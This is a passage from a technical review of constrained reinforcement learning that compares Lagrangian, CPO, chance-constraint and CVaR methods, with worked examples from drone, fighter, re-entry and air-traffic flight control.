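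Cheng and colleagues use the method with a diffusion policy, which produces each command by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. They attribute the instability of ordinary Lagrangian training to the irregular shape of the learned objective, which the added curvature smooths near the constraint boundary. They report fewer violations than earlier methods, with competitive reward. They classify their method as one that enforces safety on average, so individual flights can still exceed the limit.

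*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most elaborate of these rules. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) treats everything other than the multiplier that changes the cost, including noise and the policy's own learning, as a single disturbance. It estimates this disturbance from recent costs and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. The method also introduces the budget gradually. If training starts at a steady cost of 5 with a budget of 1, the temporary target falls smoothly to about 3.9, 1.8 and 1.2 after one, three and five time constants. This avoids a large jump in the multiplier at the start but tolerates early violations.

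Zhang and colleagues compared the three kinds of multiplier within four learning algorithms on two driving tasks. The algorithms were PPO, its older relative trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and DDPG and TD3, which learn from stored experience. The table gives the percentage of training in which the policy violated the constraint.

| Algorithm and task | Original rule | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
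| PPO, CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3, CarPush | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the lowest rate in every row, although the improvement was slight for DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal. For PPO on the same task, the reported spread was about ±20 percentage points, so the ranges for PID and ADRC overlap.

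The paper's headline result is that ADRC reduces violations by up to 74 per cent, their magnitude by 89 per cent and average cost by 67 per cent. These figures match a single comparison in its sensitivity study, between PID and ADRC with one gain at its best setting, for PPO on RacecarGoal. In the main results for the same algorithm and task, the reductions are about 35, 55 and 39 per cent. The sensitivity study also weakens the claim that ADRC needs little tuning, since changing that gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20 to 70 per cent.

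Violation rates measured during training include those of policies that no one would deploy, so Zhang and colleagues also tested final policies on a simulated swimming robot. With PPO, the violation rate was 28 per cent under PID and 14 per cent under ADRC. With TRPO, it was 38 per cent under PID and 12 per cent under ADRC. ADRC is a real improvement, but even its lower rate of 12 per cent is far from what a pilot means by a limit.

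### When a price is enough

It is not obvious that any price can produce the right policy. For a given λ, let D(λ) be the largest value of

reward − λ(cost − d)

that any policy can achieve. This is never less than the best reward within the budget, because the policy that earns that reward has a cost of at most d and so pays no net penalty. The lowest value of D(λ) over all prices is therefore an upper bound on the constrained optimum. The difference between the two is the *duality gap*, and a gap of zero means that the best price recovers the optimal reward.

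Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget. The second requirement is called *Slater's condition*.

The delivery drone from the previous section shows the result at work. Its direct route earns 100 and spends four seconds below the floor, its detour earns 60 and spends none, and the budget is one second. Here

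D(λ) = max(100 − 4λ, 60) + λ,

which is 85 at a price of 5 per second, 70 at a price of 10 and 75 at a price of 15. The lowest value is 70, exactly the reward that the linear program found.

The proof relies on mixing policies. Any weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy, whose reward and cost are the same weighted averages of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, so its curve has no dips that would be unreachable for every λ. This argument fails if the drone may not randomize. The best reward within the budget is then 60, while the lowest D(λ) is still 70, leaving a gap of 10.

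A neural network cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can come within ε of any policy, the resulting loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000ε for 0.999. But they concede that most networks in use do not meet this condition, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. For example, a bell curve over headings cannot represent a policy that sends a drone left a quarter of the time and right otherwise, and its mean might point between the two routes.

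The result also assumes that the probabilities of what happens next are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the probabilities may lie anywhere in a range and the policy must meet its constraint in the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. A designer who wants a limit to hold over a range of possible winds therefore cannot assume that a Lagrangian method will find the best policy.

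### A budget of zero

A budget of zero, which a hard constraint needs, violates Slater's condition, because no policy can have a negative cost.

Slater's condition also limits how large the Lagrange multiplier needs to be. Suppose some policy earns reward R and keeps its cost below the budget by a margin φ, and let P be the constrained optimum. At the optimal multiplier λ*, that policy's Lagrangian value is R + λ*φ, which cannot exceed P, so λ* is at most (P − R)/φ. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses a bound of similar form, 2/φ. Its "zero violation" refers to constraints on occupancy measures, and hence on averages. With a budget of zero, φ is zero, so this argument gives no bound on λ*.

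The method can still work without the bound. With a budget of zero, the drone takes the detour on every flight whenever the multiplier λ is above 10 per second, and the gap is still zero. Linear-programming duality guarantees a finite multiplier when there are finitely many states and actions and some policy meets the budget. Continuous problems may have no finite multiplier that is large enough. Suppose that spending an average of c seconds below the floor earns an extra reward of √c. The best choice is then c = 1/(4λ²), or 0.0025 seconds when λ is 10. Raising λ to 100 reduces this a hundredfold, but no finite λ makes it zero.

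Setting d = 0 also means that λ can never fall, because the update rule adds η times a cost that is never negative. Every violation in a batch raises λ permanently, including violations caused by the random commands the policy tries while learning. If violations keep occurring, the penalty eventually outweighs the reward. A small positive d lets λ fall again, but the constraint then permits some violations.

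### Average and final policies

Constrained learning can be harder than ordinary reinforcement learning even when the correct multiplier is known. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) remarks that zero duality gap makes finding the multiplier look like the only added difficulty. In the drone example, the correct multiplier is exactly 10, which gives the direct route a score of 100 − 40 = 60, the same as the detour, so training does not favor the one-quarter mixture over either route. At 9.9 the drone should always take the direct route, and at 10.1 it should always take the detour.

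The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not solve this problem, because it concerns the value D(λ), not the cost of the policy at any particular update. At λ = 9.9, D(λ) is 70.3, close to the optimum of 70, yet the best policy for that λ incurs four times the allowed cost on every flight.

A guarantee about the average is much easier to obtain. Each update raises λ by at least η(cost − d), so after K updates

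average of (cost − d) ≤ (final λ − starting λ) / (ηK).

In the five-round run, the right-hand side is 0.4/(0.1 × 5) = 0.8, and the average cost was 1.8, which is 0.8 above the budget of 1. If λ never exceeds 10 and η is 0.1, the average cost over all the policies after 1,000 updates is at most 0.1 above the budget.

But an engineer normally installs one saved policy, or *checkpoint*, whose cost may differ greatly from the average. Suppose the budget is 1 and training alternates between a policy with a cost of 0 and a policy with a cost of 2. The first lowers the Lagrange multiplier by η and the second raises it by η, so the alternation can continue indefinitely. The average cost is 1, but no checkpoint has that cost. Depending on when the checkpoint is saved, the engineer might install a needlessly cautious policy or one that has a cost of twice the budget.

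The engineer could keep both policies and toss a coin before each flight. This reproduces the average, so the theorem applies to what the aircraft does, but half the flights would use the policy with a cost of 2. A more natural choice is a single checkpoint that appears to meet the budget. The evidence for that policy comes from its own test flights rather than from the theorem. Those flights should be new, because among hundreds of checkpoints with noisy cost estimates, the lowest estimate is probably low partly by chance.

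### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed CPO so that every policy during training, not just the last, would come close to meeting the constraint. At each update, CPO computes a new multiplier from the current estimates instead of carrying one over from earlier updates.

Each CPO update searches for the policy that most increases reward while keeping the estimated cost within the budget. The search is limited to a *trust region*, the set of policies whose choices differ little from the current policy's in the states the current policy visits. CPO measures this difference by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and requires its average to be at most δ.

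The cost estimate comes from flights already flown with the current policy. It compares the new policy's actions with the current policy's in the states that the current policy visited. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), this works for small policy changes because the estimate and the true cost have the same value and slope at the current policy. The estimate gets worse as the new policy visits different states. A policy that descends slightly more steeply may bring the aircraft close to its floor in conditions that never occurred in the earlier flights.

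For a large network CPO simplifies the problem further. It treats reward and cost as straight-line functions of the network's parameters θ, and the trust region as an ellipsoid:

maximize gᵀ(θ − θₖ)

subject to c + bᵀ(θ − θₖ) ≤ 0 and ½(θ − θₖ)ᵀH(θ − θₖ) ≤ δ.

The vectors g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, the matrix H defines the shape of the trust region, and c is the current cost minus the budget.

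In a simple example, a policy has two parameters, and its trust region is a circle of radius 0.2. Reward rises one for one with each parameter, while cost rises one for one with the first only. The current cost is 0.9 and the budget is 1. An unconstrained step would increase each parameter by 0.141 and raise the cost to 1.041. CPO instead increases the first parameter by 0.1, which uses up the remaining budget, and the second by 0.173. The constraint reduces the predicted gain in reward only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.273.

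If the cost were 1.5, no step of length 0.2 could bring it down to 1. CPO would then take a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and reduces cost as far as the trust region allows. Two recovery steps would lower the predicted cost to 1.3 and then 1.1, and an ordinary update would then be possible again.

Achiam and colleagues prove that after an exact CPO update the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most

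d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected change in future cost, in any state, from taking the new policy's action there instead of the old one's. The bound is valid but usually too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and a typical δ of 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If in some state the new action leads on average to one more violating step, then ε = 1 and the bound is 1,400 above the budget. Yet a cost of 1 per violating step, discounted at 0.99, cannot add up to more than 100. To bring the second term down to 1, δ would have to be about two million times smaller.

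Achiam and colleagues say that a version of constrained policy optimization with strict guarantees would take steps too small to be practical. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which adapts the method to constraints on individual states, also gives up strict guarantees so that it can take larger steps.

Even this loose bound does not apply to the software used in practice, because it assumes an exact solution based on exact expectations. The software uses linear approximations and estimates all the slopes from a finite batch. It then shortens the proposed step until the estimated cost is acceptable, but this check uses the same batch and is therefore subject to the same errors. The bound also does not apply when the current policy is so far over the cost limit that only a recovery step is available.

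Achiam and colleagues therefore add a margin by raising the cost in states where a learned model predicts that a violation will soon follow. In their experiments, this almost completely offset the approximation errors. It would suit an altitude floor particularly well, because the policy would be penalized during the descent, while it could still pull up in time.

### CPO and Lagrangian training compared

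Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots ranging from a point mass to a simple humanoid. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task, while the Lagrangian method used for comparison often overshot or overcorrected. With the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method approximately met its constraint until the robot learned to run, at around update 350. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

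The advantage did not hold up well in later tests. According to Stooke and colleagues, the 2019 comparison that introduced Safety Gym found that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. *Saute RL* (2022) found little to choose between them on Car Goal, a Safety Gym task, and reported the spread of costs between episodes during training as well as the mean:

| Method | Mean cost | Exceeded in 10% of episodes | Exceeded in 1% of episodes |
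|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with the original multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| TRPO with a PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |

The PID multiplier gave the lowest mean cost of the four methods, but also the highest cost in the worst 1 per cent of episodes. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between the two multipliers even after considerable tuning, so the ranking in the last column may be chance. Chance is less likely to explain why the worst episodes had several times the mean cost under every method, or why all three constrained methods had much the same 10 per cent figure as the unconstrained one.

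Feng (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, attributes violations to maximizing reward at every update. This is consistent with how CPO works, since its best step uses the whole budget when the constraint limits the reward, as in the two-parameter example. If the cost estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, about half of such steps will exceed the budget. Feng's algorithm becomes more conservative when a violation is likely and reduces violations by up to 99 per cent against the baselines, though that figure comes from the most favourable comparison.

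Better estimates would bring the average closer to the budget but would not reduce the variation between flights. A Lagrangian multiplier changes only between batches and is not used after training, so an aircraft that has already spent 30 seconds below its floor faces no higher penalty for the next second. For mobile-phone networks, where base stations have energy budgets that must hold in every run, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) compared multipliers updated between episodes with penalties that rise during an episode as the system uses up its budget, in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*. One policy trained with the rising penalties came close to its final performance after a single training episode, but under tight budgets the penalty could rise too late. Neither method guaranteed that every run would stay within budget, so Jeong and colleagues also blocked any action that would exceed it.

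## Constrained learning applied to flight control and guidance

Flight researchers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward as the aircraft approaches or passes a limit, end the episode when it goes too far, or do both. Neither method sets a budget. Some researchers who use constrained learning have applied the budget to something other than the limits a pilot would name. Where the budget did cover such limits, policies with a low average cost had still flown thousands of unsafe flights in training.

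### Penalties and early endings

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* uses both a reward penalty and episode termination. The penalty applies to angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which determines when the wing stalls. It is zero up to a warning angle, then rises steeply at first, reaching 82 per cent of its maximum halfway to the limit and its maximum at the limit. Its weight is high enough that a drone close to stalling can lose reward even while it is closing on its target. Beyond the limit the penalty stays constant, so at any given step a large excess is penalised no more than a small one. The simulator ends the episode only when the angle of attack passes 60 degrees, well beyond an ordinary stall, or when the drone leaves the band between 10 m and 1,000 m.

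Ending an episode early acts as a penalty equal to the reward the policy would otherwise have earned. A policy learns to avoid this when continuing would earn it a lot of reward, but it may learn to end the episode when continuing would bring mostly penalties.

Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, compared TRPO, which ignores cost, with methods that learn from it, using a simulated car. The car received a reward of up to 1 per step for driving close to 70 miles per hour, for up to 1,000 steps, and the episode ended if it left the road or came too close to the car ahead. Each violating step incurred a cost of 1, including steps spent speeding or following with too little headway, which did not end the episode. TRPO disregarded speeding but had fewer unsafe episodes than any of the methods that learned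 from the cost, because leaving the road would have forfeited the rest of its reward. The other methods appear to have learned to crash, because a crash incurred a cost of 1 and prevented all later cost, whereas staying on the road and speeding for 100 steps would incur a cost of 100.

An altitude floor could produce the same result. If each step below the floor adds 1 to the cost and the episode ends when the aircraft hits the ground, a policy that has taken the aircraft below the floor can keep the total cost down by crashing quickly. The designer could remove this incentive by also adding 1 for every step left in the flight at the time of the crash.

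Another weakness of penalties is that they encourage a policy to trade limit violations against other goals. Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection*, trained a policy to protect a simulated F-16 from its pilot's commands. Conventional envelope protection fades out the pilot's pitch command as the aircraft nears its limits. The learned policy instead adds a restoring pitch rate of between −20 and 30 degrees per second. It receives a reward of 0.1 for each step it survives, and penalties for departing from the pilot's command and for exceeding limits on angle of attack, load factor and pitch rate. The episode ends with a reward of −400 if at least two of these quantities are beyond their limits for two seconds, and −600 if any one exceeds its limit by 50%.

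The penalties grow with the square of the excess, so a load factor 10 per cent over its limit costs only 0.01 before weighting. Suppose that following the pilot exactly would take the load factor 20 per cent over, and that the penalty for falling short of the command is also a square, in the same units. If the policy allows an excess x, it pays

(0.2 − x)² + wx²,

where w is the relative weight of the limit. The best choice is x = 0.2/(1 + w), which is 10 per cent over the limit for equal weights and 2 per cent when the limit has nine times the weight. No finite weight brings the excess to zero. Starting the penalty early helps, and Catak and colleagues do this for angle of attack, at 90 per cent of the limit, but their penalties on load factor and pitch rate start at the limit itself.

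The learned and conventional protections both held the limits under constant pitch commands of 25 and −10 degrees per second. When the pilot rolled at 60 degrees per second and reversed the pitch command from up to down, the conventional protection failed but the learned one succeeded. Catak and colleagues also tested pitch commands between −10 and 25 degrees per second in steps of 0.5. At the lowest command, the aircraft briefly exceeded its negative limit, which they did not count as a failure because they defined failure as an excess of at least two seconds. They counted failures per flight, but with a tolerance that a pilot might not accept, since a wing responds to the load at each moment.

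When a roll command was added, the policy handled all but two runs. Training had never included roll commands, so the network gave little weight to roll. The policy's protection therefore depended on which manoeuvres the designer had put into the simulator, much as average cost depends on the mix of starting states.

### A fixed-wing aircraft with three limits

In their flight experiment, Squires and colleagues directly compared constrained methods on limits of the kind a pilot sets. A simulated aircraft weighing about 7 kg had to keep its speed between 15 and 20 m/s, its pitch within a range with an upper limit of 10 degrees nose-up, and its altitude above 400 m. It started at 500 m and 17.5 m/s and flew a course of five waypoints. Each waypoint was 100 m beyond the previous one, up to 25 m to either side, and up to 25 m higher or lower.

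The policy chose thrust, load factor and bank angle ten times a second. It received a reward of 0.01 for each metre of progress towards the next waypoint, and a bonus of e^(−d/25) for passing the waypoint at a distance of d metres. Each step beyond any limit incurred a cost of 1, and an episode counted as unsafe if it contained one such step, so the experiment measured violations both per step and per flight. Squires and colleagues trained each method five times.

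| Method | How it treats the limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Ignores them | Highest reward, high cost throughout |
| CPO | Restricts each update to meet a cost budget | Near-zero cost only late in training; did not solve the task |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian term | Puts one price on cost | Near-zero cost only late in training; did not solve the task |
| Feasible Actor Critic | Sets a price that varies with the state | Less unsafe behaviour, much lower reward than TRPO |
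| Unrolling Safety Layer | Adjusts each command until a learned model predicts acceptable cost | Like TRPO until the adjustment began after two million steps; then less reward and no gain in safety |
| Barrier override | Replaces unsafe commands, using a model of the aircraft | Reward comparable to TRPO, no unsafe episodes |

Every method except the override had at least 10,000 unsafe episodes during training. A flight over the course lasts almost 300 steps, so an average of 0.1 violating steps per flight is close to zero but could still mean a violation on one flight in ten.

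The limits also conflicted with the task. At the maximum pitch of 10 degrees, an aircraft climbs about 17 m over 100 m, but the next waypoint could be 25 m higher. If the same angle applies to descents, about three legs in ten were too steep, and roughly five courses in six contained at least one such leg. On the steepest leg, an aircraft that kept within its pitch limit would miss the waypoint by nearly 8 m and lose about a quarter of its bonus. Flying faster than 20 m/s also increased the discounted return, because later rewards came sooner and were discounted less. Squires and colleagues deliberately placed waypoints beyond the envelope and attribute the override's slightly lower reward to this.

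The altitude floor was much easier to respect. The last waypoint could lie below it only if the course descended by more than 100 m, which happens on about one course in 3,800. According to the override's formula, an aircraft descending at 10 degrees and 17.5 m/s also needs less than 1 m of height above the floor to recover, compared with 31 m for the much faster aircraft in the earlier pull-up example. Once a policy could follow the course even roughly, most of its violations must have involved speed or pitch, so the experiment is weak evidence about altitude floors.

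The override also used information about the aircraft that the other methods lacked. It checked each command against a *barrier function*, which measures how much room the aircraft has left to stay within its limits. If a command failed the check, the override could fall back on a manoeuvre that levelled the wings, raised the nose and held the speed constant. Squires and colleagues derived both the barrier function and the manoeuvre from the aircraft's equations of motion, which contain no wind or sensor error. They proved that the manoeuvre keeps the aircraft within its limits under those equations, so zero violations are expected when the model is correct. The other methods had to learn from violations how to stay within the limits, so the result shows the value of a good model more than any defect in their learning algorithms.

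The override also changed what the policy learned during training. The version in the main comparison used a trained network to find a safe command close to the policy's own. A much cruder version substituted the full recovery manoeuvre whenever it intervened. In the aircraft test, the crude version earned nearly the same reward, intervened least often and trained 1.7 times faster. Squires and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to avoid the states that triggered such drastic interventions.

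### A budget for control-surface movement

*Online Safe Flight Control Method Based on Constraint Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies a variant of CPO to a simulated drone. The policy moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder to follow target pitch and yaw angles. The cost at each step is proportional to how far the control surfaces have moved since the previous step, and the expected discounted total cost must not exceed 8. This constraint does not cover altitude or angle of attack. Instead, the simulator ends the episode with a reward of −10 if the drone descends below 2 m or its angle of attack exceeds 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees).

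Limiting the average suits control-surface movement fairly well, because a single rapid deflection may be the right response to a gust, while constant rapid movement wastes energy and disturbs the aircraft. Unconstrained TRPO tracked the targets by moving the surfaces often and far, which the study describes as a serious hazard.

Ordinary CPO and PPO both failed to learn the task. The variant gives the policy an "extra safety budget" by relaxing the constraint at first and tightening it during training. The policy could therefore learn to track with large movements before it learned to reduce them, and it finished with close to TRPO's reward and less surface movement. Like the falling budget that Zhang and colleagues used, this method allows violations early in training.

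The study then simulated 100 flights with winds of 5 to 60 m/s and random errors in the aerodynamic model. The trained policy scored 82.5 out of 100, and a version that kept learning during flight scored 100. The score combines the share of stable flights, tracking quality and consistency between flights, but does not count flights that exceeded a limit. A perfect score is therefore good evidence of tracking, but it does not show that the drone stayed within its angle-of-attack limit.

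### Entry vehicles

A controller cannot keep a vehicle well away from its limits during atmospheric entry. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026) considers a descent from 93 km to 10 km, during which the speed falls from 7,378 m/s to about 150 m/s. Aerodynamic forces must remove nearly all of that speed and steer the vehicle without damaging it. Guidance designers usually limit the heating rate, the aerodynamic load, and the dynamic pressure, which is half the air density times the square of the speed.

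The best trajectory tends to run along these limits. Mooij's *Simple Adaptive Re-entry Guidance for Path-Constraint Tracking* states that a vehicle minimizes its total heat load, which allows a lighter heat shield, by staying at the maximum heating rate for as long as possible, until it reaches its maximum mechanical load. A constraint that only has to hold on average works poorly here, because a policy that aims exactly at the limit will often exceed it.

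*Method for Constrained Computational Guidance and Control with Application to Hypersonic Entry* (Palmer and Rao, 2026) addresses the same difficulty without learning. The method repeatedly solves for the best remaining trajectory during the flight. When the vehicle nears a limit, the method adds a penalty that favours trajectories with a wider margin, because once the vehicle crosses the limit, there may be no feasible trajectory left. Palmer and Rao tested it on a reusable launch vehicle flying as far to one side as possible, a task whose ideal trajectory spends a long time on a limit.

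Papers on learned guidance have usually stated margins less explicitly. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) trains a policy for a gliding shuttle that must stay above 20 km in altitude and 600 m/s in speed, with its flight path within 20 degrees of horizontal. The simulator clips the commanded angle of attack to ±45 degrees and the commanded bank angle to ±89 degrees, but it cannot clip altitude or speed because commands affect them only indirectly.

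van Mierlo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Trajectory Optimization*, makes a stronger claim. He used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards some randomness in order to keep exploring, and handled the limits with a penalty function. The policy controls bank and angle of attack and tries to fly as far as possible in each direction, which maps the vehicle's *footprint*, the area on the ground it can reach. He reports that all the trajectories stayed within the limits on dynamic pressure, g-load and temperature. This is a claim about every flight, as a pilot would want, rather than an average.

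He also simulated 100 million trajectories with random commands, and the learned policy's footprint was 5.1 per cent larger than the footprint of those trajectories. This is an impressive test of range, but random commands can't show how often the learned policy would exceed a limit. The simulation also has only three degrees of freedom, so it models the vehicle's path but not its rotation. A real vehicle could overshoot the commanded angle of attack, and even a small overshoot could exceed a load limit if the trajectory already runs close to it.

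### Routing around climate hotspots

An average limit is easier to justify in air traffic planning. Aircraft warm the climate partly through contrails and nitrogen oxides, whose effect depends on where and when the aircraft fly. In *Aircraft Trajectory Planning for Climate Hotspot Avoidance Considering Air Traffic Complexity*, Baneshi, Cerezo Magaña and colleagues trained a policy to route flights around the regions where this effect is greatest. The policy was rewarded for reducing traffic complexity, a score for how hard the traffic is to manage. The score rises when aircraft with different headings, speeds or flight phases share the same airspace.

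All the aircraft shared one policy, trained with a multi-agent form of PPO, but each had its own Lagrange multiplier and a cost threshold of zero. An aircraft could change its speed by Mach 0.03 or its altitude by 2,000 ft for the rest of its route. The traffic was drawn from about 6,000 real flights over Europe on the afternoon of 20 December 2018, but the hotspots were invented. Baneshi and colleagues compared the constrained policy with two policies that each pursued a single goal, using 100 test sets of 90 to 120 flights.

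| Policy | Change in hotspot violations | Change in traffic complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity only | −33.3% | −46.9% |
| Hotspots only | −98.1% | +12.3% |
| Constrained | −84.2% | −49.9% |

The constrained policy gave the best combination of reduced complexity and few violations, although about a sixth of the violations remained even with the threshold set to zero. It reduced complexity by three points more than the policy trained only to reduce complexity. Adding a constraint cannot improve the best achievable reward, so either the complexity-only policy had not finished learning or the difference is due to chance.

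The published formula for the multipliers may explain some of the remaining violations. It adjusts each multiplier by the cost *advantage* rather than the cost itself. The advantage measures how an action's cost compares with the policy's average in the same situation. Advantages average zero under the current policy by definition, so with a threshold of zero, a multiplier that followed this formula would hardly change, however many violations occurred. The software may differ from the formula.

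Leaving a sixth of the violations would be a failure for an altitude floor, but it may be a good result for warming, because the climate responds to the total over all flights and one aircraft can make up for another. A budget for the whole fleet would even be preferable to a threshold of zero for each aircraft, since it would exempt the few flights for which a detour causes the most trouble. But the cost has to measure the harm. Baneshi and colleagues assigned the same cost to entering a hotspot however far the aircraft flew inside it, so clipping the edge counted as much as crossing the full 40 nautical miles. They plan to account for distance in later work. Their hotspots were also only 1,000 ft deep, so a single change of altitude would clear any one of them.

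### Choosing the demand to fit the harm

Whether an average is appropriate depends on how the harm adds up.

| Quantity | What determines the harm | Suitable constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Warming caused by a fleet | Total over all flights | Average cost per flight |
| Wear from control-surface movement | Total over one aircraft's life | Average over that aircraft's flights |
| Heat load on an ablative shield | Total over one entry | Budget for each flight |
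| Altitude, angle of attack, load factor, heating rate | Worst moment of one flight | Limit at every time step |

For quantities in the last row, even a budget for each flight is too loose. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) constrains a smooth measure that gives most weight to the worst moments of a trajectory, because a limit on expected cumulative cost can allow brief violations. For a quadrotor among obstacles, a brief violation may be a collision.

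Heat load is easy to mistake for a limit that can be met on average, because it is a total over the entry. *Advances in Trajectory Optimization for Space Vehicle Control* (2021) notes that for an ablative shield, which loses material as it carries heat away, minimizing the total heat load is equivalent to minimizing the average heating rate. That average is taken over the duration of one entry, but a CMDP also averages over entries. Suppose a shield can absorb 500 megajoules per square metre, and two vehicles absorb 300 and 700. Their average of 500 satisfies the expected constraint, but the second vehicle has exceeded its shield's capacity.

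## Constraining the cost of each flight

To protect each vehicle, researchers have replaced the CMDP's limit on average cost with stricter constraints on the total cost of a single flight. A chance constraint limits the share of flights that go over budget, and a conditional value-at-risk constraint limits the average cost of the worst flights. Budget augmentation adds the remaining budget to the policy's observations and penalizes any overrun.

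### Chance constraints

Let C be the total cost of one flight. A chance constraint with budget d and allowed probability δ requires

Pr(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ.

With d = 0 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 flights in 100 must stay inside the limit throughout. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) discounts the cost. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) leaves it undiscounted, because in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

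A chance constraint is harder to train for than a constraint on the average because it depends on which costs occur on the same flight. Suppose a drone's route offers two shortcuts, each taking it below its minimum altitude for one second, and the budget is one second per flight.

| Rule for taking the shortcuts | Time below the floor | Average | Flights over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss one coin, then take both or neither | 0 or 2 s | 1 s | 50% |
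| Toss a coin at each shortcut | 0, 1 or 2 s | 1 s | 25% |
| Toss a coin at the first, and take the second only after skipping the first | 1 s | 1 s | None |

Under each rule, the drone takes each shortcut on half of all flights, so all three rules have the same occupancy measure and the linear program represents them as one policy. The third rule does best because it considers the cost the drone has already incurred.

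Lu and Yi make the remaining budget b part of the calculation. Let q(s, b, t) be the probability that a flight eventually goes over budget, starting from state s at step t with b left. If the policy takes action a, then

q(s, b, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − c(s, a), t + 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value of q is 1 once b is negative, and 0 if the flight ends with b at zero or more. Working backwards from the end of the flight gives the violation probability for any policy. To keep the table finite, the method rounds the starting budget down and each cost up, so rounding errors are on the cautious side. The method also estimates the transition probabilities once and reuses them for every candidate policy. However, it assumes a finite number of states and a planner that can solve the resulting optimization, which may be slow.

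Without such a table, engineers have to count violations, and rare ones take many flights to count. Estimating a violation probability of 1 per cent with a standard error one tenth as large takes about 9,900 flights. For a probability of 0.01 per cent, it takes about a million. Training needs a new estimate after every update.

The method of Lu and Yi also needs many samples. The number grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the margin by which the policies it is compared against stay below the allowed probability δ. They prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this except by logarithmic factors. Since ρ cannot exceed δ, 1/ρ² is at least 100 million for δ = 0.0001, and the bound multiplies this by the number of state-action pairs. If there are too few samples to certify any policy, the algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of a policy, which is the right outcome for a safety claim.

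Some methods limit the probability of a violation at each time step, which can make flights look much safer than they are. If the probability is 0.0001 per step and steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a ten-minute flight of 6,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. Violations usually come in runs, which lowers the figure. At the same per-step probability, if each flight that violates the limit does so for 50 steps, only 1.2 per cent of flights are affected.

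*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes the usual way to convert a per-flight requirement into a per-step one. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. To guarantee that at most one flight in 100 violates the limit, a designer can therefore allow a violation probability of one in 600,000 at each of the 6,000 steps. This is safe but, like a small budget on the average, far stricter than necessary when violations last many steps.

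A chance constraint can also encourage deliberate violations. The delivery drone described earlier gets more reward by flying below its floor than by taking the detour. If 1 per cent of flights may violate the limit, the best policy uses the whole allowance by taking the direct route on 1 per cent of flights, although the designer presumably meant the allowance for bad luck.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. The standard policy sometimes abandoned a delivery because failing used less energy. The paper proposes counting only the cost of successful trips, because the energy saved by a crashed quadcopter doesn't matter. With this change, the average cost of a successful trip fell from 21.8 to 19.7 in 1,000 simulations.

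The remedy removes the incentive to give up but does not forbid giving up. In a small example from the same paper, an attempt has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time, giving up has a cost of 0, and the required success rate is 25 per cent. Under the usual objective, the only optimal policy gives up on half of its trips. Under the new objective, that policy and one that always tries are equally good.

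### Conditional value-at-risk

A chance constraint treats a flight that goes one second over budget the same as one that goes over by a minute. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which comes from finance, also measures how bad the worst flights are.

The definition starts from the *value-at-risk* at level α, the smallest cost z such that at least a share α of flights cost no more than z. A limit on value-at-risk is a chance constraint in another form. CVaR at level α is then the average cost of the worst 1 − α of flights, which Chow and colleagues write as

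CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / (1 − α) }.

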